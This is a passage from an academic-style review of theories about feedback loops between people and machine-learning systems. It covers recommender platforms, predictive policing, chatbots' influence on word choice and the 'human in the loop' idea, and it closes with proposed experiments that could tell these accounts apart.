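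Guile (2023) takes a position in between. He accepts that machines learn by finding patterns in data, but considers this much narrower than what sociocultural researchers mean by learning. The false Whistles in Gravity Spy support his view, since even novices could see a difference that the classifier missed. Researchers can measure a learning loop without settling the dispute over the word "learning", by counting how often an annotator and a classifier agree. The word matters more when someone assumes that a machine with a high test score has learned what a person with the same score would have learned.

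### Loops, ladders and links

In *Loops, ladders and links*, Fourcade and Johns (2020) give the most detailed account of how both sides change, using social media as their example. They argue that people and machine-learning systems already learn in partly similar ways, and that each encourages the other's habits.

Fourcade and Johns use "loops" to describe how people and machine learning systems both come to depend on a growing supply of data. A recommendation system usually improves with more data, so platforms encourage people to respond more often. Users in turn become accustomed to searching for everything, including themselves. They measure a walk in steps, and Snapchat ranks their friendships largely by how often they interact online. Both people and machines also form judgements by accumulating evidence, which makes old evidence hard to outweigh. If a search for someone's name turns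 up 200 hostile posts and the next 50 are kind, 80% of the record is still hostile. Fourcade and Johns use this to explain why victims of identity theft or "revenge porn" find it so hard to repair their reputations.

"Ladders" are rankings, such as follower counts or the order in which a dating app shows profiles. "Links" are groupings by similarity, such as a list of accounts that someone might want to follow. An invented example shows how they work together:

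1. Mira posts about baking and motorcycles. Her baking posts average 40 likes and her motorcycle posts eight.
2. The platform ranks the baking posts higher and shows them to more people, so the gap widens.
3. It groups Mira with other bakers and recommends their accounts to her.
4. She sees what earns likes there, photographs her bread the way they do and mentions motorcycles less.
5. Her new posts make her easier to classify, and the platform recommends more bakers.

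The platform started with a simplified picture of Mira, and she has changed to fit it. Fourcade and Johns call this playing "to type". A heavy user of social media told them that "you want to mimic the behavior" of people whose approval you want. Someone who keeps acting out of character is harder for the system to classify, so an audience is less likely to find them.

Rankings also make people work to keep their position. Uber warned riders on its Egyptian website that their rating might fall if they never rated their drivers. Tinder sold a $1.99 boost that moved a profile near the top of other people's queues for half an hour. People with little time or money therefore start at a disadvantage and find it harder to catch up. Once enough people are working on their scores, the scores become a worse measure of what they were meant to show.

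On this account, people will become more alike within groups, while the groups remain distinct or multiply. Christopher Wylie, a former Cambridge Analytica scientist, searched consumer data for people who gave money to anti-gay churches and also shopped at organic food stores. He found a handful, a group that no pollster had thought to define. Platforms also limit the narrowing by adding ways to explore, because users get bored with more of the same. The Chinese app WeChat, for example, has features that introduce strangers to each other.

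Fourcade and Johns also borrow from the sociologist Gabriel Tarde, who thought that societies hold together through imitation and "counter-imitation", in which people define themselves against a model. Counter-imitation would cover writers who give up the dash because chatbots use it. Tarde's idea alone does not explain when people will copy and when they will resist, and Fourcade and Johns stress that software and the business behind it influence which they do.

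Their evidence is illustrative. Studies of separate platforms show that particular steps can happen, but none follows the same users through the ranking, the grouping and the change in behaviour. The account also predates ChatGPT, and the ladders may matter less in a private conversation with a chatbot, which has no audience or like count. Farrell and Fourcade (2023), in *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, extend the argument beyond social media. They compare machine learning to a bureaucracy because it classifies people, and to a market because it keeps adjusting who gets what.

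### Coevolution and cultural evolution

Pedreschi and colleagues are also interested in recommendation systems, but they want to model and measure the loop mathematically. They are concerned with population-wide results that no single user chose. A navigation app can give each driver a sensible route and still cause a traffic jam by sending too many of them down the same road.

Ensign and colleagues simulated software that sends police where it predicts the most crime. If two districts have equal crime but the records happen to show 11 crimes in one and ten in the other, the software sends officers to the first, where they discover another crime. The records now show 12 and ten, so the officers go back. After 90 such days the records show 101 and ten, although the districts still have equal crime. Ensign and colleagues proposed a correction that makes the software less likely to send police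 back as the crimes they discover enter the data. A fairly small change to the program can therefore change the outcome of the loop.

The coevolution account doesn't predict whether variety will rise or fall, because the result depends on the settings. In a mathematical study by Jiang and colleagues, a recommender that knew people's tastes perfectly quickly narrowed their interests. Randomness in people's choices and a larger pool of items slowed the narrowing. Fleder and colleagues found that users of a music service who saw recommendations bought more and became more similar to one another in the mix of what they bought. This flexibility is realistic, but it makes the account hard to refute, because some combination of settings can usually explain either a rise or a fall in variety unless researchers state the settings in advance.

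The study of cultural evolution starts from how people pass on customs and language. *Evolution and impact of bias in human and machine learning algorithm interaction* (2020) compares the loop between people and algorithms to a language passing down the generations. Each speaker works out rules from what they hear, then follows those rules when speaking to the next learner. An algorithm can be part of such a chain, learning from people's responses and influencing what they see next.

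A chatbot adds something that an ordinary chain of speakers lacks, because one model can talk to millions of people at once. A simple model of word choice shows why that could matter. Suppose people learn a fraction *m* of their usage from chatbots and the rest from one another. Then

People's next share = (1 − m) × people's current share + m × chatbots' share

If 40% of people say "couch" and the others say "sofa", but chatbots say "couch" only 5% of the time, the share of people who say "couch" changes like this:

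| Fraction learned from chatbots | After 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39.7% | 36.7% | 26.2% |
| 10% | 36.5% | 17.2% | 5.2% |

People end up using a word as often as the chatbots do, and the fraction they learn from chatbots determines only how fast they get there. Having many chatbots makes no difference if all of them say "couch" 5% of the time. If half of the population's chatbot use involved a model that said it 75% of the time, the average would be 40% and the word would stay in use. The account therefore predicts a loss of variety when a few models with similar habits teach a large share of the population, and a much smaller loss when the models differ.

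The calculation assumes that the chatbots keep their habits and that nobody avoids a word for sounding like a chatbot. At least the first assumption failed for "delve", since newer GPT models stopped favouring it. A better version would let the models retrain on people's speech and people react to a word's reputation, but it would add parameters whose values could be disputed.

### What the word "loop" can hide

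All these accounts describe a cycle, and *Humanwashing* warns that the image can replace an explanation. This is partly because "in the loop" has two meanings. Keeping a colleague in the loop means passing on information, normally without expecting any action. In an engineer's control loop, sensors send readings to a controller, which sends instructions back to the machinery. A firm can use the phrase in the first sense while its customers understand it in the second.

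The paper argues that most decision systems have no such return path. If a program recommends refusing a loan and an employee approves the refusal, the outcome does not usually go back to every source of the data. The phrase also leaves out who acted first, what the employee could see, and whether the refusal would have gone ahead without them, all of which affect the result. *Humanwashing* cites a review of more than a hundred studies in which people working with AI did worse than the better of the two did alone. Working together tended to reduce performance on decisions and improve it on creative tasks. It also reduced performance where the AI alone was better than the people, and improved it where the people were at least as good.

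Vagueness can be a legal advantage. Some rights under European data-protection law apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so a nominal human reviewer may exempt a system from those rules.

The paper does accept the image for interactive machine learning, in which people's feedback keeps improving the machine. But it says such systems are nowhere near ready for decisions with serious consequences and are not designed to provide oversight. The point about oversight is sound, because a thousand volunteers can improve a classifier without any of them having the power to stop it. The claim about readiness is harder to accept, because social media and shopping platforms already retrain on their users' choices, and the effects are not trivial.

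In Eedi's mathematics lessons, tutors oversaw LearnLM by checking its drafts. Some tutors said they had learned from LearnLM, but there is no sign that it learned from them. The term "human in the loop" accurately describes this arrangement but doesn't specify which side was learning.

Beer (2022), in *The problem of researching a recursive society*, raises a different difficulty. Algorithms have sorted people repeatedly for years, and each round has built on the results of earlier ones, a process he calls "data coiling". A researcher who studies one loop may therefore start with people whom several other loops have already changed. A randomised experiment can still measure what an additional machine does to them.

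### Observations that would separate the accounts

Claims about variety can conflict only if they refer to the same kind of variety. If ten listeners each play a single genre all year, a different one each, every listener is narrow but the group is varied. If they all played the same ten genres instead, every listener would have broad tastes but nobody would differ from anyone else. A study that measured only individuals would find that variety had risen, while a study of differences between people would find that it had fallen.

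With that settled, the accounts predict different things.

| Account | Prediction about variety | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's child machine | The machine stays near what its teachers reward, and they stay as they were | Raters judge new examples the same way after months of rating |
| Deviation games | New concepts come only from people | AI systems solve problems that people set but produce no concept that mathematicians adopt |
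| Social learning | It depends on the kind of exchange | People who talk with a machine tutor learn more than people who read the same conversation |
| Loops, ladders and links | People become more alike within groups, and the groups stay distinct | Users play to type less when the platform hides likes and rankings |
| Coevolution | It depends on the system's settings | More randomness in the recommendations keeps similar users' interests broader |
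| Cultural evolution | People become more alike if they learn from similar models | People who use the same model converge even without likes or rankings |

Some of these tests have partial answers. The ultimatum-game studies are evidence against the idea that teachers stay the same, at least over a short period. Yakura and colleagues' guessing game showed that a chatbot can pass on its words when no audience is watching, as the cultural-evolution account requires. It did not test whether whole groups converge.

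An experiment on a writing website could compare the last three accounts directly. Researchers would randomly assign separate communities either one shared writing assistant or several with clearly different styles. Half the communities in each condition would see likes and rankings. Within each of the four resulting conditions, researchers would retrain the assistants on members' writing in some communities and leave them fixed in others. After several months, they would compare what members wrote without an assistant.

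Cultural evolution would be the better explanation if communities with one shared assistant converged whether or not they saw likes. If convergence depended on visible likes, whichever assistants people had, the evidence would favour Fourcade and Johns. A large effect of retraining would support the coevolution account, especially if its proponents had predicted the size and direction of the effect. If the writers who shared an assistant grew less alike than the others, Tarde's counter-imitation would be the first explanation to consider.
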